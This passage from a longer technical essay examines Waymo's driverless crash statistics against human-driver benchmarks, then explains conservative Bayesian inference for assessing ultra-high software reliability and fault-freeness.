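Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has now almost covered that distance. It reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. It drove them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered the release of these figures in September.

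Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The gap is wide enough that, even with only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from 85% to 99%.

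The count of three may rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity of the injury, and lists the case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Waymo's figures to December 2025, which cover about 170 million miles, also imply three such crashes, so the last 100 million of those miles seem to have added none. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance, but some of Waymo's police reports may still be outstanding.

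### Counting the deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate. It says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison and that it intends to add one later. Its comparisons include every crash in which something hit a Waymo in traffic or a Waymo hit something, regardless of fault. Two known fatal crashes before the end of June 2026 fit this rule:

- In January 2025, a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles an hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco. One was an empty Waymo, according to Hastings and Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a law firm's web page.
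- In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix, was slowing to turn into a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the motorcyclist falling into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died in hospital, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) recounts.

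CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) covers a third death, in Dallas in August 2026. The death occurred after the June cut-off and in a city outside the comparison.

Neither of the first two crashes appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human figures also include blameless drivers, such as those hit at a red light. Excluding the two Waymo crashes would be fair only if those drivers were excluded too. The contact rule can also leave out crashes that a Waymo helped to cause. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes such a crash because nothing touched the Waymo, just as police data leave out human drivers whose vehicles made no contact.

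The human benchmark must also use the same unit as Waymo's data. RAND's figure of 1.09 is for people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) count drivers, which matches Waymo's unit. They found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

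| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to bring the bound below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 136 million |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 215 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 286 million |

With two fatal crashes, the upper bound on the autonomous vehicles' fatal crash rate is just above the human rate. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance on average, and their chance of having two or fewer is 6%, so the evidence narrowly misses the usual 95% standard.

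About 15 million more miles without a fatal crash would be enough, which is less than a month's driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026. The 95% confidence would hold only if the analyst had chosen the stopping point in advance.

With no deaths, the bound would be 1.10, well below 2.2. The result is therefore inconclusive only because of two crashes that Waymo probably could not have prevented.

### From injuries to deaths

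The precision of a measured rate depends mainly on the number of events observed. Human drivers would have had about 170 injury crashes for every fatal one on Waymo's routes, so a fleet can measure its injury crash rate in a small fraction of the distance it needs for fatal crashes. The table gives counts implied by Waymo's percentages, with the two known fatal crashes added. Its intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rates.

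| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer (79% to 85% fewer) |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer (77% to 85% fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer (85% to 99% fewer) |
| Death | 6 | 2 | 67% fewer (96% fewer to 21% more) |

To get from injuries to deaths, an analyst needs one more quantity:

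rate of fatal crashes = rate of injury crashes × share of injury crashes that are fatal.

If the share of injury crashes that are fatal is the same for Waymo as for human drivers, 82% fewer injury crashes means 82% fewer fatal ones. The benefit would disappear only if a Waymo injury crash were 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as a human driver's. That seems unlikely in everyday traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which are usually less severe than intersection collisions, and Waymo has 96% fewer intersection collisions that cause injury than human drivers. But a low rate of injury crashes cannot rule out a rare software fault that has no effect until it causes a high-speed crash.

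Extrapolating from the 95% reduction in serious crashes to fatal ones already looks too optimistic. If Waymo also had 95% fewer fatal crashes, the expected number would be 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. With an 82% reduction, the expected number would be 1.1, and two would not be surprising. These numbers are small, but there is a plausible reason why fatal crashes would fall by less than serious ones. As an autonomous car avoids the crashes it can prevent, a larger share of those that remain are caused by other drivers. A Tesla that hits stopped traffic at 98 miles an hour is likely to kill someone, regardless of who or what is driving the stopped cars.

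Waymo also offers more direct evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But because the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had, they cannot reveal failures peculiar to the software.

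### The IIHS comparison

Teoh and colleagues provide a check from outside Waymo, although Waymo supplied the mileage figures. They studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 using reports that companies operating automated vehicles must send to the federal road safety agency.

Most of these reports describe events that a human driver would not report to the police, such as scraping the underside of the car while entering a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was controlling the vehicle, or were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

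Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied considerably between cities.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
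|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means very little, since one crash fewer would have made it about 48% lower. The San Francisco figure is based on enough crashes to take seriously, and it is the least favourable of the results from larger samples. Streetsblog (2026) suggests it may only reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes people report to the police. Waymo states in its data notes that California's police records systematically miss crashes that damage only property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

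IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that the present system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates. The sample includes 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were serious enough to report, but the distance the cars drove is unknown.

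The researchers think their method will also become impractical as fleets grow, because people will not be able to read every report. They want the agency to require standardised mileage figures from every operator.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exact, and warned that this made their mileage figures too low. The rate also fell over time, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Because billions of human miles are on record, chance variation in the benchmark matters little compared with the analyst's choice of which human miles to use.

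Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers in San Francisco depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 0.67 per million miles. Waymo reports that this is 90% lower than the human rate, which it puts at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues' data give a human rate of only 1.28, which would make Waymo's rate 48% lower.

Part of the gap comes from under-reporting. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct its human benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage. Teoh and colleagues instead account for under-reporting by removing minor crashes from Waymo's record.

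Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and busy districts have more crashes per mile. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco during the study. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it relies heavily on an adjustment that its own researchers helped to develop. It also cannot account for time of day, because public mileage data are annual averages.

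Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so the injury figures partly reflect how often the cars drive empty. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

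Streetsblog also objects that the human standard is much too low because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe", but consider it a legitimate comparison with how people really drive. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody has that figure. According to Quartz (2026), other critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo.

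### Miles from different software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover every version of its software and hardware since 2020, and its operating area grew throughout that period. The company defends combining them by arguing that smaller portions would have less statistical power and that recent driving has the most influence. The first half of 2026 accounts for about 37% of the total. Safety researchers also often pool data from several manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic braking.

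Pooling miles across software versions is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service has performed so far. It does not establish the failure rate of the current software, which may be higher or lower than the average for earlier versions. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June 2026, after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A fault like this can affect the whole fleet at once, and if an update introduced it, the good record of earlier versions does not protect against it.

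Suppose an assessor counted only the current version's miles, and that version had been in service for one month. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, it would have covered about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 63 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its average rate, about 11, so a month is long enough to detect a large rise in injuries. But a month without a death would support an upper bound of about 18 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate. To claim more for a new version, the assessor has to justify giving some weight to earlier versions' miles, and Bayesian methods can make that weight explicit.

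## How conservative Bayesian inference works

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, but nobody has evidence detailed enough to justify a complete one for failure rates near one in a billion. A complete prior gives a probability to every range of values, such as the range between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹ or everything below 10⁻¹². Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the beliefs that assessors can defend, which may be a single one. It then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support. The resulting confidence in the claim is a guaranteed minimum for any assessor whose full beliefs fit the stated ones.

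### What a convenient curve adds

The usual alternative is to fit a standard probability distribution to the assessor's stated beliefs. The beta distribution fitted to the contrast agent's risk showed how much confidence this can add beyond what the assessor stated. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this practice is dangerous when the record contains few or no failures.

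At very low failure rates, the curve can even make testing look unnecessary. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and fits an exponential curve to this belief. Under that curve, the chance that the pfd is above 10⁻⁹ is one in ten billion, so the assessor is practically certain that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁹ before running any tests.

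The uniform prior has a similar effect. With it, Littlewood and Wright's reactor system needed 4,602 failure-free demands for 99% confidence that it would survive the next 46. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) keeps only three probabilities from the uniform prior: that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The least favourable prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

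### How the method began

Bishop and colleagues introduced CBI to examine an informal argument they had met in real safety cases. In the discussions about Sizewell B, some people seemed to reason that if the evidence made them reasonably confident that the pfd was better than 10⁻⁴, they could treat a claim of only 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether such a safety margin could ever justify ignoring the remaining doubt.

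They considered an expert who is confident, with probability 1 − x, that the pfd is at most y, and who will say nothing more. For this expert, the probability of failure on the next demand is the average pfd under the prior. That average is highest if the pfd is exactly y whenever the expert is right, and 1 whenever the expert is wrong:

y(1 − x) + x.

The figure can't be lower than x, the expert's doubt. To claim 10⁻³ as though it were certain, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident of 10⁻⁴. "Reasonably confident" falls far short of this, so the informal argument fails without test results.

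A short test helps a great deal, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005. Before testing, the lowest probability of failure on the next demand that the expert can safely use is 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, this figure drops to 0.00057. The least favourable prior now puts the remaining 1% of probability at a pfd of about 0.02. A system with that pfd fails often enough to affect the result but still has a fair chance of surviving 50 demands.

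Further testing can never bring the figure below 0.0005, because the least favourable prior has the other 99% of its probability at exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues thought this too harsh, since most experts would expect a better pfd after a very long clean record. The expert could state a second belief about some lower value, but people are very poor at judging the tails of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that simple, carefully verified software has no faults. This belief also allows stronger predictions of future operation.

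### Reducing the search to a few points

Infinitely many priors fit any short list of beliefs, so assessors can't check them one by one. Suppose an assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals and gives each interval a probability. By Salako and Muhammad's Proposition 1, every prior that fits these beliefs gives exactly the same answer as a fitting prior that puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, so the assessor needs to consider only priors of this simpler kind.

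Let g(p) be the probability of the observed record if the pfd is p, and let f(p) be the probability of both that record and the event the assessor wants to predict. Given the record, the probability of the event is r, the average of f over the prior divided by the average of g over the prior.

1. Since r is the ratio of the two averages, the average of f(p) − r × g(p) over the whole prior is zero.
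2. A continuous function takes its average value over an interval somewhere in that interval. Moving all of the interval's probability to that point therefore leaves the overall average unchanged.
3. After the same move in every interval, the overall average is still zero, so the new prior also gives the answer r.

The search now only has to find the worst position for one point in each interval. For claims that the pfd is below some bound, f jumps to zero at the bound, so the proof also has to divide the range there.

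The priors this search produces look absurd as descriptions of belief. For example, one might allow a pfd of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁹ and nothing in between. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that nobody has to hold such beliefs. The doubts that follow from them are legitimate because the beliefs are consistent with everything the assessor has stated. The worst-case prior also depends on the test results, so nobody could adopt it in advance.

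### The basic case

Suppose the assessor believes with probability t that the pfd is at most e. The claim is that the pfd is at most b, a less demanding figure than e, and the system has completed n independent trials without a failure. A system with a pfd of p does this with probability (1 − p)^n. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also covers records with failures. For a clean record, their argument comes down to four steps:

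1. Divide the possible pfds into three ranges (up to e, between e and b, and above b) and replace each with a single point.
2. Any probability between e and b supports the claim. The stated belief does not require any there, so the worst-case prior has it all above b instead.
3. The probability t must stay at or below e. It supports the claim least at e itself, where a clean record is least likely.
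4. The remaining 1 − t counts against the claim. It does so most strongly just above b, where a system that misses the target has the best chance of a clean record.

The assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n].

To reach a confidence of c, the assessor needs about

n = ln[c/(1 − c) × (1 − t)/t] / (b − e)

trials without a failure. The expression in square brackets is the factor by which the tests have to raise the odds in favour of the claim.

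Take e = 10⁻¹⁰, b = 10⁻⁹ and a required confidence of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. If t is 0.9, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1, so the tests have to raise them by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11. The natural logarithm of 2.11 is 0.747, and

n = 0.747 / (9 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁸.

| Prior confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻¹⁰ | Factor by which tests must raise the odds | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁹ |
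|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | None |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.83 billion |
| 70% | 8.1 | 2.3 billion |
| 50% | 19 | 3.3 billion |
| 10% | 171 | 5.7 billion |
| Classical bound, no prior | | 3.0 billion |

CBI requires less testing than the rule of three if the assessor's prior confidence is above about 56%, and more if it is below. The two methods can require different amounts of testing because 95% confidence means something different in each.

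Even with the strong prior, the test is impractical. If each trial is an hour of operation, 0.83 billion trials take about 95,000 years on one machine. The prior reduces the number of trials by a factor of 3.6, but Butler and Finelli's problem requires a reduction by a factor of many thousands. For modest targets, the same reduction can make a test feasible. An assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of failure per trial is at most 10⁻⁴ needs about 830 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻³, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

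The saving also depends on the gap between e and b. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the pfd is no higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the number of trials rises to 1.5 billion, and for 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ it is 7.5 billion. If e equals b, testing cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%, because no test can distinguish a system exactly at the limit from one negligibly above it. Starting from a stronger belief helps little. Even 90% confidence that the pfd is zero reduces the requirement only from 0.83 billion trials to 0.75 billion. As Zhao and colleagues point out, no amount of failure-free testing supports a claim stricter than e. The stated belief allows the pfd to be exactly e, and the claim would then be false.

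### When the result is too harsh

An assessor who finds the minimum unreasonably low may have beliefs they have not yet stated. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, recommends examining the set of priors and "pruning" those the assessor finds unbelievable. The assessor has to do this before seeing the test results, because doing it afterwards would mean changing a belief to avoid an embarrassing conclusion.

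One extra prior belief can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose the assessor in the worked example is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and can also defend 94% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁹. At most 6% of the prior probability can then lie above 10⁻⁹, and the number of failure-free trials required drops from 0.83 billion to 0.22 billion. As the assessor adds more such beliefs, the CBI result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior. CBI therefore lets an assessor choose how much to assert, but asserting less requires more testing.

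In the basic case, where the assessor has asserted little, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, however long the record. This happens because the stated belief allows the 90% to belong to a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad defend a similar zero in their own analysis, arguing that people who find it too conservative overlook how little the assessor was prepared to say. Zhao and colleagues avoid the zero by having the assessor also state a tiny lower bound on the failure rate.

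### What can justify the prior confidence

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that regulators can certify airliners only because they never rely on testing alone. Regulators start with strong confidence that the system contains few or no critical faults. Assessors need grounds for that confidence. In the basic case, the engineers set e as a design target, and the assessor judges t after reviewing how well the evidence shows that they achieved it. This evidence includes independent tests, verification results, the quality of the development work and experience with comparable systems.

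Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of earlier systems, verified in the same way, that turned out after long operation to have no safety faults. The assessor then lowers that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident in a pfd of 10⁻³ partly because the developers had to meet level SIL 3 of IEC 61508.

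The track records of earlier systems can support a reliability target of 10⁻³, because a few thousand demands on each system would show whether it met the target. For a target of 10⁻⁹, Littlewood and Strigini object that, for most development methods, nobody has established that the earlier systems were that reliable. Confidence that a simple program has no faults may avoid this problem, because it can come from analysis of the design instead of track records.

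### Asking experts for a number

Formal methods can turn expert judgement into probabilities. An interviewer may describe several possible outcomes and ask how surprised the expert would be by each, given the evidence. The NUREG-1150 studies of nuclear reactor risk used formal elicitation for quantities with too little data. Salako and Muhammad note that such protocols aim to make judgements transparent, repeatable and less prone to bias. These protocols cannot find the correct prior, because none exists.

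Bloomfield and Rushby offer a simpler scale, on which "neutral" means 50%, "confident" means 90% and "very confident" means 99%. In the worked example, a neutral assessor needs 3.3 billion failure-free trials, a confident one needs 0.83 billion and a very confident one needs none. Few people could reliably say whether they are "confident" or "very confident".

A high figure may also reflect optimism that the assessor had before reading any evidence. To check for this, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the assessor's confidence before and after reading it. One of their measures is the logarithm of the later confidence divided by the earlier one. An assessor who moves from 0.5, which is neutral, to 0.9 scores log₁₀(0.9/0.5) = 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". They also recommend varied evidence. After one successful test campaign, another success is expected and adds little, but a clean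 result from a different method, such as static analysis of the code, can add more.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a well-known experiment that raises doubts about whether people can supply such probabilities. Psychologists described a woman called Linda, who had been active in student politics, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. Most people chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a kinder interpretation, that people were judging how well the description supported each statement. That may defend people's reasoning, but it is a problem for CBI, which requires the probability that a claim is true. A thorough verification report may support a claim of 10⁻¹⁰ very well while the claim remains improbable.

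### The objection that the prior does the work

In the worked example, the assessor's opinion contributes odds of 9 to 1, and 0.83 billion trials only double them. A critic can fairly say that the conclusion comes mostly from that opinion. The same is true of Littlewood and Strigini's example of the million-hour prediction, and Salako and Muhammad accept that the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result for ultra-high reliability.

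CBI is conservative about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified, but it accepts the assessor's stated prior confidence, t, without checking it. If the assessor states 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, then 0.83 billion clean trials justify 68% confidence in the claim instead of 95%. No theorem protects against this error, and the name "conservative" can make it easy to overlook.

Defenders of CBI can reply that other methods depend on the prior just as much and make the dependence harder to see. A regulator can ask an applicant why t is 90%, and can work out what happens if it is 70%. The tail of a fitted curve is much harder to question. Zhao and colleagues say that CBI lets people trust the inference step but does not solve all the problems of ultra-high reliability. That seems right, because CBI lets people argue about one or two engineering judgements instead of statistics,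 though those judgements may still be impossible to settle.

Attempts to calculate such judgements have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from every proposal by altering the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they tried to check an argument's logic and measure its strength at the same time. They have since published a new method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their approach to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can yet obtain a reliable absolute figure. It predicts that comparisons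 between arguments will be more useful.

Experiments could test whether assessors' confidence is accurate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed one to validate a theory of certification in which confidence gained from following standards leads to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation.

### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that statisticians studied more general versions of the problem before CBI, under the name of robust Bayesian analysis, which examines how far a conclusion depends on the prior and the statistical model. A robust analysis gives the highest posterior result as well as the lowest. In the worked example, the assessor's confidence in 10⁻⁹ could be from 90% to 100% before the tests, and from 95% to 100% after 0.83 billion tests without a failure. The upper figure is 100%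 because all the remaining probability might lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹. If t were 50%, the range after the same tests would be 68% to 100%, and a robust analyst would conclude that the answer is very sensitive to the prior.

CBI uses only the lower end of the range, because a regulator wants to know whether the worst case is acceptable. In decision theory, this is a form of Γ-maximin, which recommends the action whose worst expected outcome is best. Here, the actions are accepting the system and rejecting it.

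Theories of imprecise probability let people state a range instead of a single number. An assessor might say that t is between 70% and 90%. In the basic case, the guaranteed confidence always rises with t, so a cautious assessor would use 70%, and the number of trials needed is 2.3 billion.

### A different worst case for each claim

The worst-case prior for one claim may be favourable for another. Bishop and colleagues warned of this in 2011. Zhao and colleagues show how reusing the prior for a different claim leads to false optimism, comparing the claim that the pfd is probably below a bound with the similar-sounding claim that the average pfd is low.

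The difference can be large. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident of 10⁻¹⁰ and the system has completed only a million trials, all without failure. The table shows the results under the worst-case prior for each claim.

| | Worst-case prior for confidence in 10⁻⁹ | Worst-case prior for the average pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Where the doubtful 10% lies | Just above 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Posterior confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁹ | 90% | 96% |
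| Posterior average pfd | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁶ raises the average pfd the most, but a million trials would probably have exposed it, so a failure-free record is strong evidence against it. A system just above 10⁻⁹ would almost certainly have passed. An assessor who used the right-hand prior for both claims would find 96% confidence in 10⁻⁹ and stop testing after a million trials, although the guarantee requires 830 million. Using the left-hand prior for both would make the average pfd look about 200 times lower than the worst case. Each new claim therefore needs its own search for the worst-case prior.

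The guarantee also holds only for a given body of evidence and a given statistical model. Salako and Muhammad discuss a comparison by Popov (2026) between a CBI analysis that treated an autonomous vehicle as a black box and a Bayesian analysis that distinguished between the vehicle's modes of operation. The CBI result was sometimes more optimistic, because its worst-case search covered only priors for the simpler, black-box model. For the same reason, a CBI result that assumes independent trials is not guaranteed to be conservative if failures tend to cluster.

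## Predicting failure-free operation from a chance of fault-free software

People who run a reactor or a fleet of cars mainly want to know whether it will get through the next year, or its whole life, without an accident. A bound on the failure rate can help answer this, but very low bounds usually can't be established. CBI can also be applied directly to the chance that a system that has completed n demands without a failure will complete the next m without one.

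That chance can be high if the assessor has some reason to believe that the software contains no faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, argued for using such beliefs, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to combine them conservatively with a failure-free record. A fault here means a defect that could cause the kind of failure in question, such as an accident, so a fault-free program may still have harmless bugs.

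### Why a chance of no faults helps

Suppose the assessor gives the software a probability p of being fault-free. If it is, it will survive any number of demands. If it isn't, it has some pfd, q, and survives m demands with probability (1 − q)^m. The overall chance of survival is

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^m.

The second term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the first does not depend on m. An assessor who is 90% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will never fail. A bound on the pfd does not guarantee any such minimum. For example, a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 demands, a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 and almost no chance of surviving a million.

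Fault-freeness also carries over to new sites more easily than a pfd does, because the pfd changes with the operational profile. A fault-free program stays fault-free as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses are the same.

Strigini and Povyakalo point out that 90% confidence that software has no catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy aviation's requirement that no catastrophic failure is anticipated in the life of an aircraft type. Few people would accept this if the remaining 10% chance of faults could mean a crash on one flight in a hundred. The assessor also needs evidence about how the software would behave if it did have faults, and failure-free operation provides some.

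### The most damaging failure probability

The assessor has said nothing about how the remaining probability, 1 − p, is spread over pfds above zero. The worst case follows in four steps:

1. Take any such spread and replace it with a single pfd, q, chosen so that n failure-free demands are exactly as probable as before. By Hölder's inequality, this can only lower the predicted chance of surviving m more. A spread includes some very low pfds, which would do well over a long run.
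2. With all the doubt at q, the chance of surviving the next m demands is
[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n].
3. If q is close to 1, a single success practically rules it out. If q is close to 0, the software hardly ever fails. The prediction is close to 100% in both cases, so it is lowest somewhere in between.
4. Calculus finds the lowest point. In Salako and Muhammad's corollary for records without failures, the guaranteed chance there equals (1 − q)^m × (n + m)/n.

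The result is simplest when m = n. If s stands for (1 − q)^n, the guaranteed chance is 2s, and putting this into the expression in step 2 gives

(1 − p)s² + 2ps − p = 0, so s = √p / (1 + √p).

The chance that the software survives as long again is therefore at least 2√p / (1 + √p). For p = 0.9 this bound is 97.4%, compared with a chance of one half for an assessor with no useful prior knowledge.

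After n failure-free demands, the most damaging pfd in this example is about 0.72/n. For n = 1,000, that is one failure in about 1,400 demands. Software with this pfd had a 49% chance of passing the test and has a 51% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 demands.

A uniform prior would greatly understate this risk. If the assessor keeps the 90% but spreads the other 10% evenly over all pfds between 0 and 1, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is about 1 in 18,000, instead of 1 in 38.

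Assessors who can justify more beliefs get a better guarantee. For example, if the assessor is also 99% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵, the guaranteed chance of surviving another 1,000 demands rises from 97.4% to 99.7%. Salako and Muhammad's corollary allows several ranges of pfd, each with its own probability. The worst-case prior puts each range's probability at the point in that range nearest the most damaging pfd.

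### How far ahead the prediction reaches

The guarantee depends on the ratio of future to past operation, regardless of how long the record is. In the table, "no prior knowledge" means the assessor treats every constant failure rate as equally likely. The other columns show the worst case for each prior probability that the software is fault-free.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | No prior knowledge | 10% belief | 50% belief | 90% belief | 99% belief |
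|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 83% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 21% | 65% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% | 60% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 52% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Testing adds the most confidence when the planned period of operation is short compared with the testing already passed. If a protection system expects 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 in testing, it has at least a 97% chance of never failing in operation, even if the assessor gave it only a 50% chance of being fault-free before testing.

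When the prediction covers a hundred times as many demands as the test, the test adds only half a percentage point to a 90% belief. The most damaging pfd is now much lower, about one in 21,000 after 1,000 failure-free demands. Software with that pfd would pass the test 95% of the time but would almost certainly fail within the next 100,000 demands.

### Certifying a little at a time

An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification provide only about a thousand. Rushby, writing with Littlewood and Strigini, argues that regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole lifetime. If those aircraft make 5,000 flights, a 99% belief that the software is fault-free and 1,000 test flights guarantee at least a 99.4% chance that it causes no catastrophe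 in that period. The 5,000 flights then add to the evidence for the next six months.

This theory also explains why more evidence of correctness should count as evidence of a lower failure rate, a question Rushby had raised earlier. Meeting more of DO-178C's objectives makes the assessor more confident that the software has no relevant faults. The three authors call this the first scientific explanation of how such certification works.

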